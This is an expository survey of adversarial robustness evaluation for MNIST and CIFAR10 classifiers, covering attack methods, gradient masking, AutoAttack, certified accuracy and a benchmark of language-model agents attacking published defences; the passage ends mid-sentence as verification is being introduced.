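# Adversarial robustness on MNIST and CIFAR10: smallest perturbations, certificates and how long reported results hold

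## What a robustness figure on MNIST or CIFAR10 measures

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an image classifier to keep its answer when somebody slightly changes an image's pixels. Neural networks trained only for accuracy mostly lack it. A change too slight for a person to care about can turn a correct answer into a wrong one if it goes in the right direction. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) already put the literature on adversarial examples at more than 3,000 papers. Much of it reports results on two collections of very small pictures, the MNIST digits and the CIFAR10 photographs.

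A robustness figure is usually a percentage of test images. It may come from an attack, which searches for a harmful change and can miss one; an exact solver, which finds the smallest harmful change; or a verifier, which tries to prove that no harmful change of a given size exists and can fail even when that is true. These procedures can give quite different percentages for the same network.

### The two datasets

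MNIST consists of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with pixel values from 0 to 255. US Census Bureau employees wrote half of the test digits, and high-school students wrote the other half. The employees wrote more neatly, and their digits fill the first 5,000 places in the test file, so evaluating only the first thousand test images is an easier test than evaluating all 10,000.

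CIFAR10 consists of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky, who created it with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, set aside 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit.

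Small images became the standard for proofs because proofs take a lot of computation. Deciding whether a network has an adversarial example near a given image is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, lists the largest dataset that each family of verifiers can handle. For every complete family (one that decides every case, given enough time), that dataset is MNIST or CIFAR10. Small images allow small networks, which take less computation to verify. Verifiers have become much faster since, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) still describes hard cases as often infeasible with a reasonable amount of computation. The networks have also stayed small. Those in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*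 (2026) have between about 166,000 and 1.05 million adjustable parameters.

### Classifiers, norms and distances

A classifier takes an image $x$, here a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and computes one score, called a logit, for each class. Its answer $f(x)$ is the class with the highest logit. Most work on exact methods concerns ReLU networks, whose layers alternate between weighted sums and the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These networks are piecewise linear, and exact solvers depend on this property.

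To say that a change is small, one needs a way of measuring it. Two norms dominate:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i |x'_i-x_i| \qquad\qquad \|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}$$

The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. Under L∞, every pixel value may change by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. Under L2, $\varepsilon$ limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others.

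The usual L∞ radii are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR10. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of training methods, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) both use these four. The CIFAR10 radii are written as fractions of 255 because the smallest possible step in an 8-bit image file is 1/255; 8/255 is about 0.031. MNIST radii can be ten times larger because the digits are nearly black and white, so a network can undo much of a perturbation by treating every pixel as either black or white. The common L2 radius for CIFAR10 is 0.5. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks tested under attack, uses it alongside 8/255 under L∞.

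Results under the L∞ and L2 norms do not convert simply into each other. On CIFAR10, an L∞ radius of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$, more than three times 0.5. But an L2 radius of 0.5 allows a single colour value to change by 0.5, about sixteen times 8/255. A network robust at one of these radii may therefore fail at the other. Robustness at an L2 radius of 0.5 does imply robustness at an L∞ radius of 2/255, because the L2 ball contains that L∞ ball, whose corners lie at an L2 distance of about 0.43.

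Instead of fixing a radius, one can ask how far the nearest adversarial example is. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, call this the decision boundary distance:

$$d^*(x)=\min\{\,\|x'-x\| \;:\; f(x')\neq f(x)\,\}$$

where $x'$ ranges over valid images. Their dataset UG100 pairs this exact distance with the distances that a pool of attacks reached on the same images.

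### From distances to three accuracies

Distances contain more than an accuracy at one radius does. Take a test set of $N$ images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$. If the network classifies $x_i$ correctly, then it has an adversarial example within $\varepsilon$ exactly when $d^*(x_i)\le\varepsilon$. Robust accuracy is therefore

$$R(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } d^*(x_i)>\varepsilon\,\}$$

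and one list of distances yields it at every radius. The curve starts at clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed images classified correctly, and can only fall as $\varepsilon$ grows. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, draw the same curve from the distances that attacks reach and compare attacks by the area under it. One can also go the other way: a solver that answers yes or no at a fixed radius will find the distance if one runs it repeatedly and halves the interval each time.

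The exact distance is often out of reach, and then two substitutes bracket it. An attack that returns an adversarial example at distance $a(x)$ shows that $d^*(x)\le a(x)$. A verifier that proves robustness out to $\ell(x)$ shows that $d^*(x)\ge\ell(x)$. Counting the correctly classified images whose $\ell$, $d^*$ or $a$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ gives certified, robust and attacked accuracy, and since $\ell\le d^*\le a$ on every image,

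$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{attacked accuracy}.$$

The same holds when attack and verifier work only at one fixed radius. An image with a valid certificate has no adversarial example within the radius, so it counts as robust, and every attack on a robust image must fail. For this argument to hold, the verifier must be sound, meaning it never certifies a false claim, and the attack must stay within the radius and the valid range of pixel values. Both must also use the same network and images.

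Five correctly classified images, taken at radius 0.1 with invented distances, are enough to see the ordering at work.

| Image | Proven lower bound | Exact distance | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.021 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.115 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| E | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Share above 0.1 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |

At radius 0.1, the true robust accuracy is 3/5. The attack gives 4/5 because it found an adversarial example for image B only at 0.12, although one exists at 0.05. The verifier gives 2/5 because it proves image C robust only out to 0.08, although C is robust at 0.1. The other errors in the table don't change the results at this radius, since both the estimate and the true value lie on the same side of 0.1. At radius 0.03 all three columns give 4/5, and at 0.2 all three give 1/5. The distortion from a weak attack or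 a loose proof therefore depends on how many images have their boundary close to the chosen radius. A sixth image that the network misclassified without any perturbation would count as a failure in every column, making the results 2/6 for the verifier, 3/6 for the true value and 4/6 for the attack.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) gives three robustness figures for the same MNIST network, all on the 10,000 test images at radius 0.1. Accuracy under a standard attack was 95.89%, robust accuracy computed by the paper's exact solver was 95.62%, and the best earlier certificate guaranteed 94.18%. The attack had therefore missed adversarial examples for 27 images, and the earlier verifier had failed to certify 144 images that were robust.

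For larger networks the middle number is usually missing. Melis and colleagues report the outer two for networks that they trained to be easy to verify:

| Dataset | L∞ radius | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Certified (%) | Undecided (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR10 | 2/255 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 3.31 |
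| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 0.85 |

In the first row, only two of 10,000 images remain unresolved. At 2/255 on CIFAR10, the true value could be between 65.08% and 68.39%. The clean accuracies show that each row is a separate network, trained for its own radius, so the two CIFAR10 rows do not show how one network's robustness changes with the radius.

### Same answer or correct answer

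Some papers define robustness by comparing the network's answer on the perturbed image with its answer on the original image, as Marro and Lombardi do. Others compare it with the true label, as Tjeng and colleagues do. The two definitions agree on images that the network classifies correctly. They differ on misclassified images, because such an image is at distance zero from a wrong answer but may be far from a different answer.

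A classifier that answers "cat" to every image is perfectly stable at every radius, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR10 is 10%. Stability and robust accuracy can also differ for trained networks. The CIFAR10 networks in UG100 had to be tiny for exact solving to be feasible, and with ordinary training they classify only 47.85% to 55.81% of clean images correctly, so roughly half the images may count as stable without counting as correct. The share of images with $d^*(x)>\varepsilon$ equals robust accuracy only if the count excludes misclassified images, which is why the formula above includes the condition $f(x_i)=y_i$.

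Calling the network's answer on an altered image "correct" also assumes that the small change has not altered the true label. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions, which compare the new answer with the old answer, the original image's label, or the altered image's true label. The three agree if the network classified the original image correctly and nearby images share its label. Croce and colleagues use established radii, chosen so that the label should stay the same.

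The assumption that no perturbation within the allowed radius changes an image's true label seems safe enough for CIFAR10 at 8/255 but doubtful for MNIST at 0.3. It would be plainly false at 0.5, because every image lies within 0.5 of the same uniform grey square, and a classifier can give that square only one label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested smaller radii with human judges in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered 100 random test digits to look like another digit and counted a success when more than 70% of the judges agreed on a new label. Their automatic method succeeded on 21% of the digits within 0.3 and 37% within 0.4. Editing by hand succeeded on 26% within 0.3 and 88% within 0.4.

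They then gave the altered digits to a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. Its labels matched the human judges' on 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-edited ones. The network's output stayed the same, as the certificate guaranteed, even when the alterations had turned the image into a different digit. Certified accuracy at large radii on MNIST is therefore sound evidence that a network's output is stable, but weaker evidence that it is correct.

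### What has to accompany the number

A robustness percentage can't be compared with others unless its norm and radius are given. The radius also depends on the pixel scale. Many programs subtract the mean pixel value and divide by the standard deviation before passing an image to the network, and the same radius describes a different perturbation if it is measured after that step. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* therefore specifies pixels from 0 to 1 without normalisation. Not all papers use the usual radii. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR10 at an L2 radius of 0.25, half the radius used by the leaderboard. For L∞, it gives the largest radius at which each image's certificate holds, chosen from a grid of radii up to 16/255. Readers can use these values to reconstruct the curve of certified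 accuracy against radius at the grid's resolution.

A robustness figure also depends on which images are tested. Tjeng and colleagues used the full MNIST test set, while *Veriphi* (2026) used 512 random test images per radius, so one image changes its result by 0.2 percentage points. Marro and Lombardi drew about 2,300 test images from each dataset and kept 2,241 for MNIST and 2,269 for CIFAR10 after removing those on which the solver crashed.

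A reader also needs the name of the attack or verifier, because the label alone does not show which of the three accuracies a percentage is. Tjeng and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" for the exact value. Mao and colleagues use the same phrase for the share of robust images but estimate it with attacks, so their published numbers are upper bounds.

Certified accuracy depends on how long the verifier runs, so the time limit should be reported along with the verifier's name. *Veriphi* allows 60 seconds per image, Mao and colleagues allow 1,000, and Tjeng and colleagues allow 1,200. Even with 1,200 seconds, Tjeng and colleagues could not decide 3% of the test images for one MNIST network. A network that Mao and colleagues trained on adversarial examples for MNIST at radius 0.1 was harder to verify. Its accuracy under attack is 98.97%, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images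 within the limit, and the benchmark lists its certified accuracy as approximately zero. Its robust accuracy could still be anything up to 98.97%, because the zero reflects only what the verifier could prove in 1,000 seconds.

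## Attacks, and how their strength changes the result

Attacked accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and under a weak attack it can be far above the true value. Some attacks take a radius and look for any adversarial example within it. Minimal-norm attacks look for the nearest adversarial example and return its distance. Most attacks of either kind follow a gradient, which is the rate at which some score changes with each pixel value. A white-box attack uses access to the network's parameters, which makes it possible to compute the gradient in one backward pass, while a black-box attack uses only the network's outputs.

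### Attacks within a fixed radius

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label $y$. The attack moves every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum $w\cdot x$, this changes the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, the largest change possible within the L∞ radius. That change grows with the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, weights of average absolute value 0.1 and a radius of 0.1, the score shifts by 7.84, although no pixel has moved by more than 0.1.

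Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be fooled by the same step that fools a linear classifier. On MNIST at radius 0.25, the step produced an error rate of 99.9% in a linear classifier and 89.4% in a neural network. Training the network on such examples reduced its error rate on them to 17.9%.

A network is not linear over the whole radius, though, so the gradient at the original image can point the wrong way further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

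$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ clips each pixel to the allowed radius and the valid range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD both to train networks and to test them, and started each run at a random point within the radius. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 at radius 0.3. On CIFAR10 they took 7 steps of 2/255 at radius 8/255 during training, and 20 such steps in their hardest test.

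They also found that networks trained on fast-gradient examples at a large radius had no robustness against PGD. The single-step attack produces a narrow set of examples, so a network can learn to recognise those and remain vulnerable to everything else. A low error rate under the attack used in training, like the 17.9% above, is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

### Minimal-norm attacks

DeepFool, an attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the network as linear near the current image, works out where the nearest decision boundary would then be, and steps there. Write $z_\ell$ for the logit of class $\ell$ and $\ell_0$ for the network's original answer. In the notation of *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), slightly adapted, the attack first picks the class whose boundary looks nearest and then moves towards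 it:

$$\ell=\arg\min_{\ell\neq\ell_0}\frac{|z_\ell(x_k)-z_{\ell_0}(x_k)|}{\|\nabla z_\ell(x_k)-\nabla z_{\ell_0}(x_k)\|_2}$$

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\frac{|z_\ell(x_k)-z_{\ell_0}(x_k)|}{\|w_k\|_2^2}\,w_k,\qquad w_k=\nabla z_\ell(x_k)-\nabla z_{\ell_0}(x_k)$$

If the original class's score leads another class's by 2 and the difference between their gradients has length 4, the estimated L2 distance to the boundary is 0.5. The real boundary is usually somewhere else, so the attack moves to the estimated point and repeats the calculation there. It stops at the first image that the network labels differently, without checking for a closer one.

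Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the size of the perturbation into the quantity that the attack minimises. For a chosen wrong label $t$, their L2 attack solves

$$\min_\delta\;\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\,0\Big)$$

The function $f$ is positive until $t$ has the highest logit and zero from then on. The constant $c$ sets how much a failure counts relative to a larger perturbation. If $c$ is too small, the search stays near the original image and never crosses the boundary. If $c$ is too large, the search may cross far from the nearest point on the boundary. The attack finds a suitable $c$ by binary search. It writes the altered image as $\frac12(\tanh w+1)$, which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, and searches over $w$ without restrictions. To find the nearest adversarial example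 with any wrong label, one runs the attack once for each wrong label and keeps the closest result.

Searching for $c$ takes a lot of computation. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values and took 10,000 steps for each, so attacking one image towards all nine wrong labels would take 1.8 million steps. The choice of $f$ also matters, as distances differed by up to a factor of three across the seven candidates they compared. On MNIST with a random target label, the average L2 distance was 3.47 for the logit difference and 4.35 for a version built on cross-entropy. They traced the difference to the gradient of the cross-entropy version, which averaged $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large near the boundary.

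The Brendel-Bethge attack approaches from the other side. As *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) describes it, the search starts at an image that the network already labels differently, far from the original, and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. Near the boundary the gradient is most likely to be informative. Let $b$ be the gradient of the logit difference at the current point $x_k$, and $c_k$ the change in that difference needed to land on the boundary. Each step then solves a small problem:

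$$\min_\delta\;\|x-x_k-\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad b\cdot\delta=c_k,\;\;\|\delta\|_2\le r,\;\;x_k+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

The new point should be as close to the original image $x$ as possible while staying on the estimated boundary. The limit $r$ keeps the step short enough for the estimate to hold. The objective can use either the L2 or the L∞ norm.

PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner can all stop at a point that no small move improves, even when a nearer adversarial example exists elsewhere. A ReLU network can be searched differently because it is exactly linear within each of many regions, and finding the nearest adversarial example inside one region is easy. Searching every region would give the exact distance, but there are far too many, so Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, sampled 400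 or 500 per run. Their attack showed that the other three had overestimated L2 robustness, in some cases by a large margin, for networks trained against L∞ perturbations and for networks trained to be provably robust. A later section covers how far attacks remain from the exact optimum on small networks.

### Steps, restarts and the loss

Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network per dataset with attacks of increasing effort. The percentages below are accuracies under each attack.

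| Attack | MNIST, radius 0.3 (%) | CIFAR10, radius 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| Fast gradient | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2 | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8 | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4 | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3 | – |

On CIFAR10, a 20-step attack lowers accuracy by ten points more than a one-step attack. An attack with few steps is too weak partly because it can't move a pixel across its whole allowed interval. At 0.01 per step, 40 steps can move an MNIST pixel by at most 0.4, but the interval allowed at radius 0.3 is up to 0.6 wide, so a run that starts near one end can't reach the other.

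When an attack uses restarts, an image counts as robust only if every run fails. On MNIST, 20 runs of 40 steps found more adversarial examples than one run of 100 steps, but took eight times as many steps in total.

An attack with too few steps can also make one network look more robust than another when it isn't. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) trained two CIFAR10 networks without any defence, one of them with an unusually strong penalty on large weights. At an L2 radius of 0.5, PGD with five steps left the penalised network with 7.11% accuracy and the other with 0.12%. With 100 steps, the penalised network's accuracy fell below 0.1%.

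The choice of loss matters as much as the number of steps. With cross-entropy, a very confident network can leave the attack without a gradient. If the correct class's logit is 110 higher than every other, the other classes have probabilities of about $10^{-48}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then also zero, so PGD does not move. Dividing all the logits by 10 raises those probabilities to about $10^{-5}$ and restores the gradient without changing any of the network's predictions.

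In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD on 1,000 test images against a CIFAR10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Without division, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

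### Gradient masking and adapted attacks

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients mislead an attack even though adversarial examples still exist within the radius. Defensive distillation, an early case, trains a second network to imitate the softened output probabilities of a first network with the same design. Its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that it stopped attacks by making the logits larger. They changed a standard attack to shrink the logits again, made two other minor changes, and got the network to assign their chosen wrong label to 96.4% of MNIST images. Their later minimal-norm attacks, which work on logits directly, succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks.

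Masking can occur unintentionally. One of the undefended CIFAR10 networks that Lee and Chandrakasan trained kept 6.26% accuracy under PGD at radius 4/255. When they attacked the surviving images again, targeting the second most likely class, where the loss was not close to zero, accuracy dropped to 0.10%. They also found that a perturbation switches some ReLU units on or off, so a gradient that was correct at the original image is wrong at the perturbed one. A fast-gradient step at 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units in one network.

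Other defences mask gradients through operations that have no useful derivative, or through randomness that changes the network's output from run to run. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and broke most of them by exploiting this weakness. The number broken was seven according to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), an overview of robustness testing, and eight according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Two of the techniques are now standard. If a defence contains a step without a useful derivative, the attacker replaces that step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient, but still runs the real defence to check the result. If a defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

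The reason to adapt an attack to each defence is that robust accuracy covers every perturbation within the radius, while a fixed attack tries only some of them. If a defence happens to block that attack's search method, the measured accuracy rises but robust accuracy doesn't change. Past results support this argument, since Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analyses showed to be ineffective.

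### AutoAttack

Adapted attacks take time and expertise to design, and two evaluators may design different ones, which makes their figures hard to compare. Croce and Hein therefore assembled AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every network. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, or APGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole allowed region, and adds some momentum from the previous step. At fixed checkpoints (after 22, 41, 57 and 70 of 100 steps, and then more often), it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if either of two conditions holds. The first is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. The second is that the best loss has not improved since the last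 checkpoint and the step size has not changed. With ordinary PGD at a fixed step size, the loss levels off early, so a run of 1,000 steps may be hardly stronger than a much shorter one.

The first version of APGD maximises cross-entropy. The second uses the difference of logits ratio, a loss that Croce and Hein designed to resist the scaling problem:

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

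where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 multiplies the top and the bottom alike, so the loss stays the same. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which it runs separately for up to nine wrong labels. On MNIST and CIFAR10 that covers all of them.

The third attack, FAB, is a minimal-norm attack that, like DeepFool, uses a linear approximation of the decision boundary. AutoAttack again runs it once per wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It needs no gradient, so it can succeed where gradient masking stops the other three.

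Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks, most of them for CIFAR10 or MNIST. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The table shows a few of these results, including large drops for networks by Wang and Zhang, by Pang and colleagues, and by Xiao and colleagues. All percentages are accuracies under L∞ attack, at radius 0.3 for MNIST and about 8/255 for CIFAR10.

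| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Mądry, CIFAR10 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR10 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Pang, CIFAR10 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao, CIFAR10 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

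APGD with cross-entropy left the network by Pang and colleagues with 89.48% accuracy, while APGD with the other loss reduced it to 0%. FAB found no adversarial examples for the network by Xiao and colleagues, leaving its accuracy at the clean value of 79.28%, but random search reduced it to 20.44%. No single component attack would have given a fair result for every network in the table.

Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR10 networks at 8/255. Sixteen had accuracies within six points of the reported figure, and the other nine fell more than eleven points below it. Accuracy under the two versions of APGD, which use different losses, differs by less than four points for fifteen of the sixteen networks and by more than thirteen for seven of the nine. The remaining two of the nine have almost no accuracy left under either version. A large gap between the results from two reasonable losses is therefore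 a useful warning that the higher figure reflects masking.

### Two defences traced from their first figures

Mądry and colleagues published their MNIST and CIFAR10 networks with the code and invited others to attack them. Under the paper's own strongest attacks, the networks kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR10. Croce and Hein list slightly different starting figures for the networks they tested, 89.62% and 47.04%. The clean accuracies also differ slightly from the paper's, so these are probably not exactly the networks in the original tables. AutoAttack lowered Croce and Hein's starting figures by 1.12 points to 88.50% on MNIST and by 3.00 points to 44.04% on CIFAR10.

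Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were all very similar. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well on their CIFAR10 network. On MNIST, Square Attack reduced accuracy further than PGD did, but the conjecture doesn't cover it because it uses no gradients. Both versions of APGD left the MNIST network with higher accuracy than the original paper's PGD with 20 restarts did.

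Other defences lost much more of their robust accuracy under stronger attacks. The CIFAR10 network by Wang and Zhang fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, well below the older network by Mądry and colleagues that it had appeared to beat. An MNIST defence by Taghanaki and colleagues fell from 64.25% to zero.

### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench, the public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test, which makes its entries comparable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 networks in RobustBench's CIFAR10 list for L∞ perturbations of 8/255. Their accuracy averages 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust network, by Amini and colleagues, reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% under attack. The best network that Croce and Hein tested at this radius in 2020 reached 59.53% under attack, so the top figure has risen by almost 16 points on the same test. All 98 networks date from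 2018 to 2024, so the 2026 ranking mostly reflects work at least two years old.

A stronger attack could still lower these figures. According to Talluri, a later attack by Guo and colleagues gave lower accuracy than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. The attack splits the loss into separate terms, because one term's gradient can outweigh the other's and misdirect the search. By this count, AutoAttack often overestimates robust accuracy, but we can't tell by how much, because a drop of 0.1 percentage points counts the same as a drop of 10.

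Two networks give some evidence of how much AutoAttack misses. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of all but one of the 49 networks, a CIFAR10 network by Qin and colleagues. They had already attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 steps and found an accuracy of 52.81%, against AutoAttack's 52.84%, so a much longer search lowered the accuracy by only 0.03 points more. On MNIST, a network by Zhang and colleagues has an accuracy of 93.96% under attack and a proven lower bound of 93.32%, so no future attack can lower its accuracy by more than another 0.64 points. Its originally reported accuracy under attack, 96.38%, was at least 2.4 points too high.

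### When standard attacks are enough

A common view is that standard attacks are now strong enough for ordinary adversarially trained networks and that only unusual defences need special attacks. This is largely true for CIFAR10 networks without randomness, tested in the norm they were trained for. Most of them lost only a few points to AutoAttack, different losses gave similar results, and far more restarts gained almost nothing in the one case with a direct comparison. However, attacks can also give similar results because they all miss the same adversarial examples, and large CIFAR10 networks have no lower bound tight enough to rule this out.

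The reply holds only if "standard" means a varied set of attacks such as AutoAttack, because PGD alone is not enough on MNIST. Of AutoAttack's four components, Square Attack gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. On one network, by Jang and colleagues, accuracy was 88.00% under Square Attack and 93.56% under the better version of APGD.

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee useful gradients. According to work that Talluri summarises, TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability under perturbation, can mask gradients at some settings of batch size, learning rate and the weight between the two aims. An evaluator therefore can't assume the standard test is enough just because a model was adversarially trained. Comparing losses, adding attack steps and trying a black-box attack can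 help reveal masking, and these checks take little compute compared with training.

The standard version of AutoAttack fails against randomised defences, because an adversarial example that works in one run may not work in the next. Croce and Hein therefore averaged each gradient over 20 computations and dropped FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness undoes them. Against this modified attack, a randomised CIFAR10 defence by Yang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 26.3% on 1,000 test images, down from a reported 52.8%. Talluri reports a similar outcome for diffusion-based purification, in which a generative model cleans the image before a classifier labels it. The robustness of this defence collapsed once evaluators computed the gradient correctly through the whole process and sampled the randomness properly.

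Another exception is a defence whose internal state jumps when the image changes slightly. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, adds a component to adversarially trained networks that compares an image's internal features with a typical example of each class. Those examples depend on the network's initial predictions for the current batch of images, so a tiny perturbation can change them abruptly. Wang states that ordinary gradient attacks are ineffective against this defence and would make it look more robust than it is. The paper therefore tests it with AutoAttack and with attacks on several smoother stand-ins for the defence, including the original classifier. This is the right kind of test, but Wang designed both the test and the defence. Outside attackers have broken many earlier defences, so the result should carry less weight than a similar figure for a plain adversarially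 trained network.

### Language models as attackers

An expert adapting an attack spends much of the time reading the defence's paper, getting the code to run and working out why the usual methods fail. AutoAdvExBench measures whether an agent built on a language model can do this work. The agent receives a description of a defence and its code, and has to produce images that fool the defence. Scoring is automatic because it only requires running the defence on those images.

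Carlini and colleagues narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 that describe sufficiently different defences and have public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a Google self-study course. The course implements real defences in code that is as simple and readable as possible, so the benchmark can separate the difficulty of attacking a defence from the difficulty of working with messy research code.

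An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the course defences. Giving the agent a paper that describes a successful attack did not improve results significantly, so missing knowledge of the attack was not the main obstacle. A successful attack in the benchmark does not settle whether a defence works, because some of the implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

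Talluri's April 2026 overview still quotes these four percentages. They come from models that are now several generations old, so they are a poor guide to what a current agent could do. If agents become good at this task, adapted attacks will take far less work, and evaluators could run them on every new defence as routinely as they now run AutoAttack.

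## Computing and proving the smallest perturbation

Attacks can miss adversarial examples because they test one altered image at a time, and at radius 0.1 an MNIST digit has more than $10^{1000}$ altered versions, even if pixels can take only the 256 values of an image file. A verifier instead computes limits on the network's output that hold for the whole region at once. For each wrong class $j$, it looks at the margin

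$$m_j(x')=z_y(x')-z_j(x'),$$

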